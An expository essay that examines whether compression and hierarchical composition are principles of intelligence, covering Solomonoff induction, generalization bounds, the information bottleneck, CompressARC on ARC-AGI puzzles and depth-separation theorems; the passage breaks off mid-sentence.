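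Training a language model lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next word fragment. This average is also the average code length per fragment when the model is used to compress the text. Building a better language model is therefore the same as building a better code for text, if the size of the model isn't counted. This equivalence holds for any predictor, good or bad, including a table of letter frequencies. The success of deep learning therefore adds no evidence for it, and it doesn't explain why deep networks predict better than other methods.

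### Solomonoff's predictor and Hutter's prize

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a predictor that uses every possible program at once. Given the data so far, x, it takes all the programs whose output begins with x and weights each one by its length:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The predicted probability that b comes next after a string x is then M(xb)/M(x). After 0101010101, a program that prints "01" forever has much more weight than one that prints those ten digits and then only ones. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the first's.

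Suppose a K-bit program can describe the source of the data. That program is in the sum with a weight of about 2^(−K), so M(x) is at least about 2^(−K) times the probability that the source assigns to x. Taking logarithms shows that Solomonoff's predictor needs at most about K bits more to encode x than a predictor that knew the source from the start. If K is 1,000, the excess is at most about 1,000 bits, even when the data run to trillions of symbols. The predictions must therefore become nearly as good as those of a predictor that knows the source.

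This result covers every source that a program can describe. It doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, because it gives simple sources more weight than complicated ones. It also suggests an argument for treating compression as a principle of intelligence. In an environment without any regularity, no system can do better than chance. Every environment in which intelligence is useful must therefore have a shorter description than a plain list of what happens in it, and a system that looks for short descriptions is looking for the regularity that makes intelligence useful.

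The guarantee applies to a predictor that nobody can build. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, call it theoretically the best possible for all prediction tasks, but uncomputable. Computing M(x) would require knowing which programs will ever print x, and no algorithm can determine that in general. The guarantee is also weak for small datasets. A one-off penalty of 1,000 bits is negligible over a trillion symbols, but someone with only 500 yes-or-no observations might learn nothing before the data ran out.

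Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended the idea from prediction to action. His theoretical agent, AIXI, uses Solomonoff's predictor to forecast the rewards of each course of action and picks the best. AIXI led to the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its rewards across all computable environments. In 2006 Hutter founded the Hutter Prize, which pays people who compress a file of Wikipedia text further than anyone has before. The prize is based on the idea that compressing well is equivalent to being intelligent. The reasoning is that a compressor can encode a sentence about the capital of France in fewer bits if it contains the fact, and a sum in fewer bits if it can do arithmetic, so compressing the text as far as possible would require most of what an educated reader knows.

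The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompression program along with the compressed file, so it rewards a small model as well as good compression. The original text is one gigabyte. A 70-billion-weight language model would compress it extremely well but still lose badly, because its 140 gigabytes of weights would count too.

### What a short model guarantees

A short model supports a guarantee about new data. The guarantee starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, applied to a single function picked before seeing any examples. The chance that the function's true error exceeds its error on n training examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

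Training picks the function after seeing the examples, so the guarantee must hold for all the candidate functions at once. To arrange this, one fixes a code for functions in advance and allows a function with a K-bit codeword a failure probability of only δ × 2^(−K). By Kraft's inequality these allowances add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

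test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where the test error is the error on new data from the same source. CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs on which Zhang's networks memorized random labels, has n = 50,000 training images. With δ = 0.05, a network with a 10,000-bit description can have a test error at most 0.26 above its training error. At 1,000,000 bits the formula gives 2.63, which is no guarantee at all, since an error rate can't exceed 1. To bring the gap down to 0.05, the network's description would have to fit into about 356 bits, the length of some 45 characters of plain text.

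Real networks are much longer than that. The 1.6 million weights of Zhang's convolutional network take about 51 million bits at 32 bits each, and the formula gives no useful bound above about 144,000 bits. The network had a much shorter description than a list of its weights, but the bound applies only once someone finds that description.

The formula does at least handle random labels correctly. Because such labels are incompressible, a network that reproduces all 50,000 almost certainly needs a description of about 166,000 bits, which is too long for the bound to guarantee anything. A short description is sufficient for generalization, but the bound doesn't show that it is necessary, so a network whose shortest known description is long may still do well on new data.

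### Reading the description length from the training run

Yang and colleagues tried to measure the description length of a trained network without looking for a compact way to write its weights. They used prequential coding, in which a learner codes each part of the data with a model trained on the parts before it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the training images, the network's starting weights and the training program, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the first block of labels with a code that treats all classes as equally likely, and both train the network on that block. Alice then codes the second block using the trained network's predictions, both train again on the two blocks, and they repeat this until she has sent all the labels.

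Alice never sends any weights, yet Bob finishes with the labels and the same trained network. Some of the bits she sent must therefore have been for the network. To find out how many, Yang and colleagues subtract what the labels would cost if Bob had the final network from the start:

regret = prequential code length − code length under the final network

A network that learns the pattern from a few examples has a small regret because it soon predicts the later blocks well. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) found that networks learn simpler and more structured mappings faster, and similarly connects compression with learning speed.

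Yang and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least as large as the average description length of the final weights. This is the length of the description needed to tell someone who knows the images and the training program, but not the labels, which weights training produced. The proof requires that the network fit the training labels almost perfectly and that many different sets of labels lead to the same weights, a condition they can't check directly. The second part fails if the network has memorized the labels so thoroughly that its weights identify them.

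They then derive a guarantee about test error from the regret, but this guarantee can't rule anything out. Their proof randomly splits a pool of examples into a training set and a test set. Their description has to include the split as well as the weights, and because of that extra length the bound excludes only outcomes less probable than one particular split. Every possible outcome happens in at least one split, so none is that improbable. The theorem is correct, but it is compatible with a network that gets every test example wrong.

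The case for regret therefore depends on the experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, batch size, random seed and two common forms of regularization. Regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on test data and on training data. Rank correlations, which compare only the order of the networks, were between 0.68 and 0.88. An earlier measure of how much information the weights hold about the training set correlated at only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, 99 networks again gave correlations above 0.9. Three of these networks had negative regret, which can't be a length because lengths can't be negative. These three were small and so heavily regularized that they got fewer than a quarter of the training labels right.

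These correlations are impressive as a practical result, since the regret needs no test set, but they are weak evidence that a short description causes good generalization. The regret adds up the loss on each block before the network has trained on it, then subtracts the loss on the same examples at the end of training. The generalization gap is also the loss on unseen examples minus the loss on training examples. The main difference is that the regret uses networks at earlier stages, trained on less data. The two would therefore be correlated whatever the cause of good generalization was.

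### The dispute over discarding detail

The information bottleneck is the best-known theory of compression inside the network. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in 1999 as a general method for summarizing data. It relies on mutual information, written I(X;Z), which is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If X is an input, Y its label and Z its representation, a good representation minimizes

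I(X;Z) − β × I(Z;Y)

The information bottleneck method compresses an input by keeping what helps to predict the label and dropping the rest. Its parameter β sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping to gain one bit about the label.

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby conjectured that deep networks compress their inputs without being explicitly trained to. In their account, the layers first gain information about the label in a fitting phase, then lose information about the input in a longer compression phase. They attributed the networks' good generalization to the compression phase. That would have been an attractive principle of intelligence, since forgetting irrelevant detail sounds useful for any mind.

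Andrew Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the compression phase depends on the type of unit. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh units, whose S-shaped curve flattens at both ends. As the weights grow during training, more inputs push these units to one end or the other, where the differences between those inputs become too small to measure. Saxe and colleagues saw no compression phase with ReLU units, which don't flatten for large inputs, and those networks still generalized. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had used poor estimates of mutual information.

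In a network without noise, exact activity values usually identify the input completely, so no information is lost. Researchers get a meaningful estimate of information loss only by sorting the activity into bins or adding noise, and the estimate depends on how they do it. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the apparent compression was geometric. The representations of similar inputs move closer together during training and end up in the same bins. This clustering may well be useful, but it is not a loss of information.

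A separate problem was that the theory itself treated the encoder, the part of the network that turns inputs into representations, as if it were fixed before seeing the data. As Yang and colleagues recount, Hassan Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found an encoder that memorizes the training labels and still counts as highly compressed. The lookup table, for example, keeps at most 3.3 bits about each CIFAR-10 image, enough to pick one of ten classes, but it is useless for new images.

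Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues repaired the theory in 2023 by adding a term for how much the encoder depends on the particular training set, which let them prove a bound on generalization. Yang and colleagues then showed that a closely related term is at most the average number of bits needed to describe the network's weights. So discarding detail doesn't guarantee generalization unless something also limits how much the encoder depends on its training set, and keeping the description of the weights short is one way to do that.

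### Text compression and benchmark scores

Language models allow a more direct comparison between compression and ability. In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues measured how many bits per character about 30 public language models needed to encode samples of text, program code and mathematical writing. They compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relation was close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area.

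The regularity is striking, but it is a correlation among models with similar designs. Larger models with more training data both compress text better and answer more questions correctly, and the correlation doesn't show whether either improvement causes the other. The code lengths also left out the size of the models, so the result concerns coding the data and is not evidence about short models. Huang and colleagues considered only base models, which are trained only to predict text. Further training by trial and error can raise a model's mathematics scores without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

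The comparison also can't separate a principle of intelligence from a fact about the data. Text records what people know, which is also what the benchmarks test. A model that has absorbed more of this knowledge should both compress text better and score higher on the benchmarks, even if compression has no special connection with intelligence beyond what people have recorded. A cleaner test would have to use data and tasks that don't draw on recorded human knowledge.

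### CompressARC, a solver that trains on one puzzle

Liao and Gu built such a test with CompressARC, a system that solves visual puzzles by minimizing description length and learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve.

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then receives one more input grid and has two attempts to produce the output grid with every cell correct. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), every puzzle follows a different rule, and solving them requires only concepts that children acquire by about the age of four, such as objects, simple shapes and small numbers.

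The idea behind CompressARC is to find the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing grid, which the program may fill in any way. A grid that broke the puzzle's rule would usually need extra instructions, so the shortest program should supply the right answer. Searching through all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu fixed the outline of a program and searched only for the values to put into it. The program samples random numbers, z, and passes them through a small neural network, which outputs a probability for each colour in each cell. The program then samples each cell's colour from these probabilities.

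Such a program is short if it takes few bits to select a suitable z and few more to correct the colours that come out wrong. CompressARC uses gradient descent to minimize an estimate of the total:

loss = bits to select z + bits to code the known grids given the network's probabilities

The loss doesn't include the missing grid. Its contents are determined by the z and weights that describe the rest of the puzzle most compactly. Each puzzle gets a new network with 76,000 weights, trained for 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

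CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier puzzles in the official training set. For comparison, Liao and Gu also trained a U-Net, a standard convolutional network for images, on each puzzle alone. It solved three puzzles out of 400 (0.75%), but they counted every puzzle whose output grid differs in size from the input as a failure.

A puzzle that Liao and Gu call "Color the Boxes" shows how the method can arrive at a rule. Light blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and the solver must colour the boxes according to their position, with red at the top, blue at the bottom, and so on. CompressARC divides z into 18 tables of numbers. During training, the information in 14 of them fell to zero. Of the remaining four, two contained the positions of the dividing lines, and another matched each direction with its colour. A person would use much the same facts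 to state the rule. In some repeat runs, the information in one of these four tables also fell to zero, and the system then usually failed to find the answer.

### How much of the credit belongs to compression

The most serious objection is that Liao and Gu put much of the solution into the network by hand. Swapping two colours, rotating every grid or changing the order of the examples turns one ARC puzzle into another equally good one. They designed the network so that such changes to its input produce the same changes in its output. They also added operations, including ones that shift a pattern by one cell and carry information along a row, column or diagonal. They used the official training puzzles to improve these designs, though not to train the weights.

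Liao and Gu acknowledge this and believe that particular layers give the system its particular abilities. CompressARC can fill gaps, crop, join dots with lines and move things a short distance. It can't count, rotate or copy shapes, detect whether a shape is connected, repeat an operation many times or plan. These limits seem to come from its layers rather than from compression itself, since a rotation has a very short description in an ordinary programming language.

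CompressARC also does not minimize the full description length. Its loss leaves out the network's 76,000 weights, which would take about 2.4 million bits at 32 bits each. An ARC grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns with ten possible colours, so listing a full-sized grid takes about 3,000 bits, and a puzzle with eight such grids about 24,000. With the weights written out in full, the program would be about a hundred times longer than that puzzle. The weights may contain far less information than that, but nobody has measured it, and Liao and Gu call the omission somewhat reckless. The experiment tests a penalty on z combined with a carefully chosen network.

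The U-Net comparison can't separate these two ingredients, because it changes the network and the loss together. A test that kept the special network but removed the penalty on z would be more informative. An older program by Greg Kamradt, which searched through candidate rules by brute force with no neural network or training, had already reached 40% on ARC-AGI-1. That score is for a private set of puzzles, so it isn't directly comparable with the 20%, but it shows that well-chosen building blocks can solve many puzzles without any learning.

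Scores have risen quickly since then. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, appeared in 2025. The table compares different kinds of systems, but their scores come from several sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

| System | Pretrained language model? | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (76,000 weights) | no | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's small transformer | no | 44% | 7% |
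| Tiny Recursive Model (7 million weights) | no | 45% | 8% |
| AlexNot (no neural network) | no | – | 13% |
| Model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch | no | – | 36% |
| Frieder's coding agents | yes | – | 87% |

Chollet and colleagues report scores of 8% for the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer, and 4% for CompressARC. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a transformer from scratch on the demonstration pairs of many puzzles together. Case and Danger describe AlexNot in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Like CompressARC, AlexNot looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle, but it searches through readable instructions and needs only 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor.

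The best systems now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the year's competition with 91.25% on the private puzzles, against 24.03% for the 2025 winner, and that three other teams passed 85%. The 36% score for a model trained from scratch comes from the same report. The entry in the last row of the table uses an open language model with 176 billion weights, whose agents write, test and revise programs that transform the grids. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) credits the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

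Supporters of compression can claim these successes too, since pretraining a language model means finding a better code for text. But compression then describes both systems, and it doesn't explain why CompressARC, which learned from one puzzle, scores 4% while a language model that learned from a large part of the written record scores 87%. CompressARC shows that a penalty on description length, together with the right building blocks, can find some rules from two or three examples, but it hasn't shown that compression is enough without them.

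### From prediction to intelligence

The general argument for compression is that intelligence requires prediction and prediction is compression, so intelligence is compression. These premises establish only that intelligence requires compression, in the way that driving requires eyesight. To conclude that intelligence is compression, one would also have to show that it requires nothing else.

Intelligence plausibly requires prediction in any system that must choose between actions with uncertain results. But code length weights every bit equally, while some bits matter more than others to a system with goals. Suppose that coding one frame of video from a car takes a million bits, mostly for leaves and road surface, and that predicting whether a pedestrian will step out would save ten. A model that saves a hundred bits by predicting leaves slightly better would compress the video more than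 one that predicts the pedestrian, but it would be worse at driving. A system with unlimited data and computing power could learn both, but one with limited resources has to choose between them based on its goals.

The theorem that prediction is compression applies only when "compression" means encoding the data. It doesn't cover shortening the model or discarding detail. An argument that uses the theorem to recommend small networks or simple representations therefore relies on two different meanings of "compression."

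Acting requires more than prediction. Two chess players could make identical predictions about every position and still play differently, because one wants to win and the other wants to teach a child. Hutter's own AIXI needs a reward and a search over possible actions in addition to Solomonoff's predictor. Case and Danger likewise treat problem-solving as search, intuition as pattern-matching, and only understanding as compression.

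A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, shows this gap. It puts a system into small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal, so the system has to choose which observations to collect before it can compress them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that by December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard software around it and 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning over from one move to the next. The change in software raised the score by about 30 points without changing how well the model compresses a given text.

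Defenders can partly answer this. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed that an agent should seek the experiences that most improve its ability to compress, so compression would also account for exploration. Frieder's agents do something similar. They test guesses about a game's rules with short series of moves, and they keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. But improving compression doesn't determine what an agent should aim for once it knows the rules.

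The deepest difficulty is that description length ignores computing time. A program that plays perfect chess can be short because it only has to follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and work backwards. It is shorter than any practical chess program, but no computer could finish calculating its first move. Encryption raises the opposite problem. A standard program can turn a 256-bit key into a trillion bits that look like coin tosses. Their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but nobody knows a feasible way to compress them or predict the next bit without the key.

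A short description, then, is useful to a real system only if the system can find it and run it in the time available. Researchers have therefore developed measures such as epiplexity, which counts only the structure a learner with limited computing time can extract. The same constraint applies to CompressARC on a small scale. Liao and Gu made the search for short programs feasible by restricting it to programs of one form, and which puzzles the system could solve depended heavily on that form.

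## Hierarchical composition and the theorems about depth

Searching for short programs is feasible only if something narrows the search, as the fixed outline of CompressARC's programs did. Many researchers think hierarchical composition could narrow it in general. A learner would build complicated things from simpler parts, and those from still simpler ones, reusing parts where it can. Deep networks look well suited to this because each layer works on the output of the layer before it.

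Theorists have tried to explain why depth helps so much in two ways. An explanation based on the laws of physics would make composition a fact about the data, while one based on computation itself would make it look more like a principle of intelligence.

### Hierarchy in the world, in the task and in the network

People use the word "hierarchy" for the process that produced the data, the function a learner has to compute, and the network. An argument about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

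A hierarchical generative process produces data through a chain of steps, each depending only on the result of the one before. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) give a simplified example in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* One bit determines whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. A random step then picks the animal's colouring, shape and posture, and the next step computes how it looks from one viewpoint. Later steps resize and move the picture and add a background.

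The target function runs the other way, from the picture to the answer "cat" or "dog". A function is compositionally sparse if one can build it from parts that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of parts grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. An example with eight inputs looks like a knockout tournament. Four parts each combine two inputs into one number, two more parts each combine two of those numbers, and a last part combines the remaining two into the answer. The definition also allows less regular arrangements, in which a part may take three or four inputs and several later parts may use the same result.

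If every number in this example can take ten values, a table for an arbitrary function of eight inputs has 100 million entries. Tables for the seven parts need only 100 entries each, or 700 in all.

A network is hierarchical if its connections are. In a convolutional network, later layers combine the first layer's small patches into larger ones.

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, warn that it is misleading to call an image compositional, because in their terms only a function of the image can be. One such function is whether a black-and-white picture has an odd number of black pixels. It can be computed by combining pixels in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, passing on only whether each subtotal is odd. This works as well for television static as for a picture of a cat, so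 the hierarchy in a task need not come from any hierarchy in the picture.

### From physical laws to layers

Lin and colleagues ask how neural networks with only a few million weights can judge well whether a picture shows a cat. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale pictures with a million pixels and 256 shades, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Writing down an arbitrary function that gives each one a probability of showing a cat would take one number per picture. Lin and colleagues propose that physics restricts the functions people care about to a tiny and unusually simple subset.

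The argument's first premise is that physical laws tend to take a particular form. Physicists describe many systems with a Hamiltonian, a formula for the energy of each possible state, and states with higher energy are usually less probable. Lin and colleagues extend the term to data of any kind by defining H = −ln p, where p is the probability of the data. In physics, H tends to be a low-order polynomial, with at most two to four variables multiplied together in any term. It is local, meaning that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and often symmetric, with the same law holding everywhere.

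These restrictions greatly reduce the number of parameters. Suppose a microphone records the air pressure at 1,000 successive moments. A general polynomial of order two in these values has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring moments interact, about 2,000 remain, and if the law is also the same at all times, only three remain. The physicist Daniel Roberts makes a similar count for systems of interacting elements in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021). With 100 elements on a three-dimensional grid, there are about 10^30 possible interactions. Allowing at most four elements per interaction leaves about 4 million, and allowing only neighbours to interact leaves 300.

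Networks can compute low-order polynomials with few units because multiplication takes few units. Near a suitable point, a smooth unit behaves like a straight line plus a small squared term. Adding its responses to u and −u cancels the straight line and leaves the square. Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, four units are enough to multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

The next premise is that data arise through a chain of simple steps. In a cosmological example, about ten numbers describe the universe as a whole. They determine the statistics of its early density fluctuations, which determine the pattern of radiation reaching the Earth. Our galaxy then adds radio noise, and a satellite turns the result into about 10^12 measurements.

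Lin and colleagues then prove that the best inference can undo such a chain one step at a time. Call the stages y_0, y_1, ..., y_n, where y_0 is the cause of interest and y_n is the data. Let T_i be the smallest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to y_i. Then

T_i = f_i(T_{i+1})

for some function f_i. The reason is that y_i influences the data only through y_{i+1}. Someone who knew y_{i+1} could learn nothing more about y_i from the later stages, so T_{i+1} already contains everything needed for T_i. Repeating the step gives the probability of the original cause as a composition of functions, one for each stage. A network could therefore remove the background, then undo the change of position and size, and then work out the animal's shape.

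The theorem shows only that the functions f_i exist, not that they are easy to compute. Encrypting a file also takes a chain of simple steps, and undoing them without the key is infeasible by design. Moreover, Lin and colleagues note that classical physics always unfolds step by step, so some chain of this form describes nearly every dataset, though perhaps inefficiently. The explanation therefore also assumes that the steps are few and that undoing them, at least approximately, takes little computation. Cosmologists have found efficient ways to undo the steps that generate their data. For photographs, the main evidence that efficient ways exist is that networks succeed, which is what the argument was supposed to explain.

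Poggio and colleagues add that their own theorems cannot support this argument. Each f_i may take the whole picture as its input, whereas each part of a compositionally sparse function takes only a few inputs.

### What it costs to remove layers

Explaining depth also requires showing that a shallower network would need more units to do the same work. Lin and colleagues call results of this kind "no-flattening theorems", and their clearest one concerns multiplication. A network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output, can multiply d numbers with 2^d units, one for each way of putting plus or minus signs in front of the numbers. Lin and colleagues prove that, for a general kind of smooth unit, no smaller layer can reach every desired accuracy. A deep network can instead multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which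 takes about 4d units at four units per multiplication.

For 20 numbers, the single layer needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 units and the deep network about 80. For 32 numbers, the figures are 4,294,967,296 and about 128.

This comparison overstates the benefit of depth, because a network with one hidden layer is the shallowest possible. A network with two hidden layers could divide the 20 numbers into four groups of five. It would need 2^5 = 32 units to multiply each group and 2^4 = 16 units to multiply the four results, or 144 units in all. Nearly all the saving comes from the second hidden layer, so the theorem gives little reason to use dozens of layers. The number of units needed also depends on the kind of input. If every input is 0 or 1, one unit can multiply any number of them, since the product is 1 only when all of them are 1.

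Other theorems cover greater depths, including one by the computer scientist Matus Telgarsky that Poggio (2025) summarizes in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*. It shows that the number of times a ReLU network's output can rise and fall grows exponentially with its depth, and that much shallower networks can match this only with exponentially many units. But standard networks tend to learn functions that change gently, and they do well on photographs, so it isn't clear that natural tasks need such oscillations.

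### Approximating a function part by part

Poggio and colleagues ask a more general question, which doesn't require the parts to be multiplications. How many parameters does a network need to approximate a function of d inputs to within an error ε? For functions with a limited slope, the answers are

one hidden layer: on the order of ε^(−d)

deep network that follows the function's graph, with two inputs per part: on the order of d × ε^(−2)

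For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, these come to 10^10 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors. As with the tables, this is because achieving an error of 0.1 takes roughly ten sample points along each variable. Ten variables have 10^10 combinations of such points, while a part with two variables has only 100. The number of inputs to the whole function no longer appears in the exponent, so the deep network avoids the curse of dimensionality. Smoothness reduces the number needed further, to about ε^(−k/m) for a part with k inputs and m bounded derivatives.

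The network's graph only needs to contain the function's graph, although any extra connections add weights to learn. The hidden constants can be large. A part that doubles small differences between its inputs also doubles any errors it receives, and in a chain of ten such parts the final error can be about 1,000 times the error of a single part. The figure for one hidden layer applies to the hardest functions of a given smoothness, but some compositional functions are easy for shallow networks. For example, depth brings no advantage for the sum of all the inputs.

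Poggio and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard one that reuses the same filters across the image and one with separate filters at every position. Both did significantly better than fully connected networks, so looking at small patches seems to matter more than reusing filters. This agrees with the large gap that Zhang and colleagues found between a convolutional network and a fully connected one. But the theorem doesn't fully explain either result. Zhang's fully connected network had enough weights to fit every training label, so it did worse because training found a function that generalized less well.

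### Why real tasks would be compositional

The theorems help only if the target function is compositional, and Poggio and colleagues admitted that it wasn't clear why practical problems should be. They found the argument from physics unsatisfactory. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid responds only to its neighbours. Purely local rules like these can simulate any physical process, though not necessarily efficiently, so a local procedure's success at a task need not reflect anything special about physics.

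Herbert Simon (1962), an economist and AI pioneer, gave a reason for hierarchy in *The Architecture of Complexity* that depends much less on particular physical laws. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. They often have to put down their work to answer the telephone, and any unfinished assembly then falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, which takes 111 assemblies per watch.

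If each part they add carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus has to add about 2.3 million parts on average to finish a watch, while Hora needs about 1,170 additions to complete the 111 assemblies in one, which makes Hora roughly 2,000 times faster. MIT course material gives Simon's own figure as 4,000 and credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out that his calculation was off by a factor of two. Either way, complex things that form step by step in a disruptive world should tend to consist of stable parts. This would apply to living things as well as watches, and in worlds with quite different physics.

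Simon's argument explains hierarchy in objects, which differs from hierarchy in tasks. Simon also conceded that important complex systems without hierarchy might largely escape our observation and understanding, so the hierarchies we see may partly reflect our own limits. In a related conjecture, Poggio and colleagues propose that the brain has to work through local steps because no neuron can connect to all the cells needed to cover a whole image, and that evolution kept such steps because they solved enough of the problems that mattered. On this view, people ask the kinds of questions that such a brain can answer. If that is right, the category labels people give photographs partly reflect the brain's hierarchy, and a network's success with those labels is partly evidence about people.

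The argument from physics is weakest for data that people make. The laws of physics explain very little of what is in a contract or a computer program. Minds and societies add patterns of their own, which need not be local or symmetric. Lin and colleagues expect drawings, text and music to be more complicated than simple physical systems but still much closer to the natural data that inspired them than to random noise. This is plausible, but they don't derive it. The argument from physics also leaves more unexplained now that networks write programs and prove theorems as well as recognize animals.

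Text has nested structure, since words form phrases and phrases form sentences. But its levels are harder to identify than those in physics, where distance or energy puts them in order. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman et al., 2026) proposes studying networks with renormalization, the method physicists use to describe a system at successively coarser scales. It identifies several candidate scales in language models, such as context length or the strength of correlations between features, but no single obvious one.

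### Every efficiently computable function

Poggio and Fraser (2024) argued in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, without relying on physics, that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) supplied a proof in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*. Poggio and Fraser consider compositional sparsity a key principle behind successful learning systems, and in their abstract they ask whether the same principles underlie human intelligence.

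The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The machine can compute any efficiently computable function in a moderate number of steps. What happens to a cell in one step depends only on that cell, its immediate neighbours and, if the machine is there, the machine's state.

We can write out the whole tape after every step, each version below the last. Every entry in this grid is a simple function of about three entries in the row above. A run of 1,000 steps can reach only about 1,000 cells, so the grid has about a million entries. A small circuit of logic gates can compute each entry, and a gate with k inputs can be split into k − 1 gates with two inputs each. The result is a graph with a moderate number of parts, each with two inputs, as the definition requires. Poggio then replaces each gate with a few neural units and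 obtains a deep network of moderate size that computes the function to any chosen precision.

These are standard facts from the theory of computation, and the new step is to connect them with the theorems about depth. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) makes a similar connection by translating explicit algorithms into networks, which can produce smaller networks than analyzing the function's structure does.

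The argument of Lin and colleagues would fail in a world whose laws were not local or whose data did not arise in simple steps. The 2025 proof is much broader and holds in any world that contains computers. No practical system could compute a function outside the class it covers on large inputs, so a learner loses almost nothing by assuming that its target is compositional. Of the claims about composition, this one comes closest to a principle of intelligence.

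But the claim is so weak that it applies to pocket calculators and sorting programs as much as to deep networks. The "moderate" number of parts can also be enormous. For a photograph with d = 150,528 input numbers, the definition permits d² parts, which is about 23 billion, or d^10, which is about 6 × 10^51. Finally, a function can have many decompositions, and one derived from the workings of a Turing machine need not contain anything like an ear or a whisker. Danhofer and colleagues say it is an open question which decomposition a network would find.

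### Functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to learn

A property shared by all efficiently computable functions can't explain why networks learn some of them and fail on others. Cryptography shows how serious this problem is. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to construct functions that are easy to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. Their construction assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as does most of modern cryptography.

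Suppose such a function maps each 128-bit input to a single bit. A small circuit with the key built in can compute it, so the function is compositionally sparse. A learner that could predict new outputs better than chance from examples could also tell the function from coin tosses, and the construction rules out any feasible way of doing that. So no practical learner, deep network or not, can learn the function from examples.

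The obstacle is computing time, not a shortage of data. A circuit with 10,000 gates takes about 300,000 bits to describe. By the earlier bound on description length, about 42 million examples are enough to keep the test error of any such circuit within 0.05 of its training error. A learner with unlimited time could search all these circuits for one that fits the data, but a real learner can't. The same difficulty made short descriptions an incomplete account of intelligence.

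Danhofer and colleagues accept this limit and conclude that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning. Poggio goes further, suggesting that sparse structure also makes optimization efficient because a learner can search the graph level by level. This search may work when the learner knows the graph and can check each part separately, but the cryptographic result rules out the general claim that sparse structure makes learning from inputs and outputs efficient.

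Other researchers also distinguish what a network can represent from what it learns. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) replies to Lin and colleagues that the interesting question is how networks find the functions that work. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) states the distinction as "existence is not emergence" and reports that compositional solutions appear only within a narrow range of network shapes, even though the theorems guarantee that they exist.

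### Staircases and worked steps

Defenders of compositional sparsity reply that real tasks have further structure that makes them learnable. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) give an exact example in *The staircase property*. Their functions take inputs x_1, x_2 and so on, each of which is +1 or −1. One target is the product of ten of the inputs:

x_1 x_2 x_3 ... x_10

This is the earlier question about black pixels in another form, since the product shows whether an odd number of the ten inputs are −1. Another target is a staircase, which adds up all the shorter products on the way:

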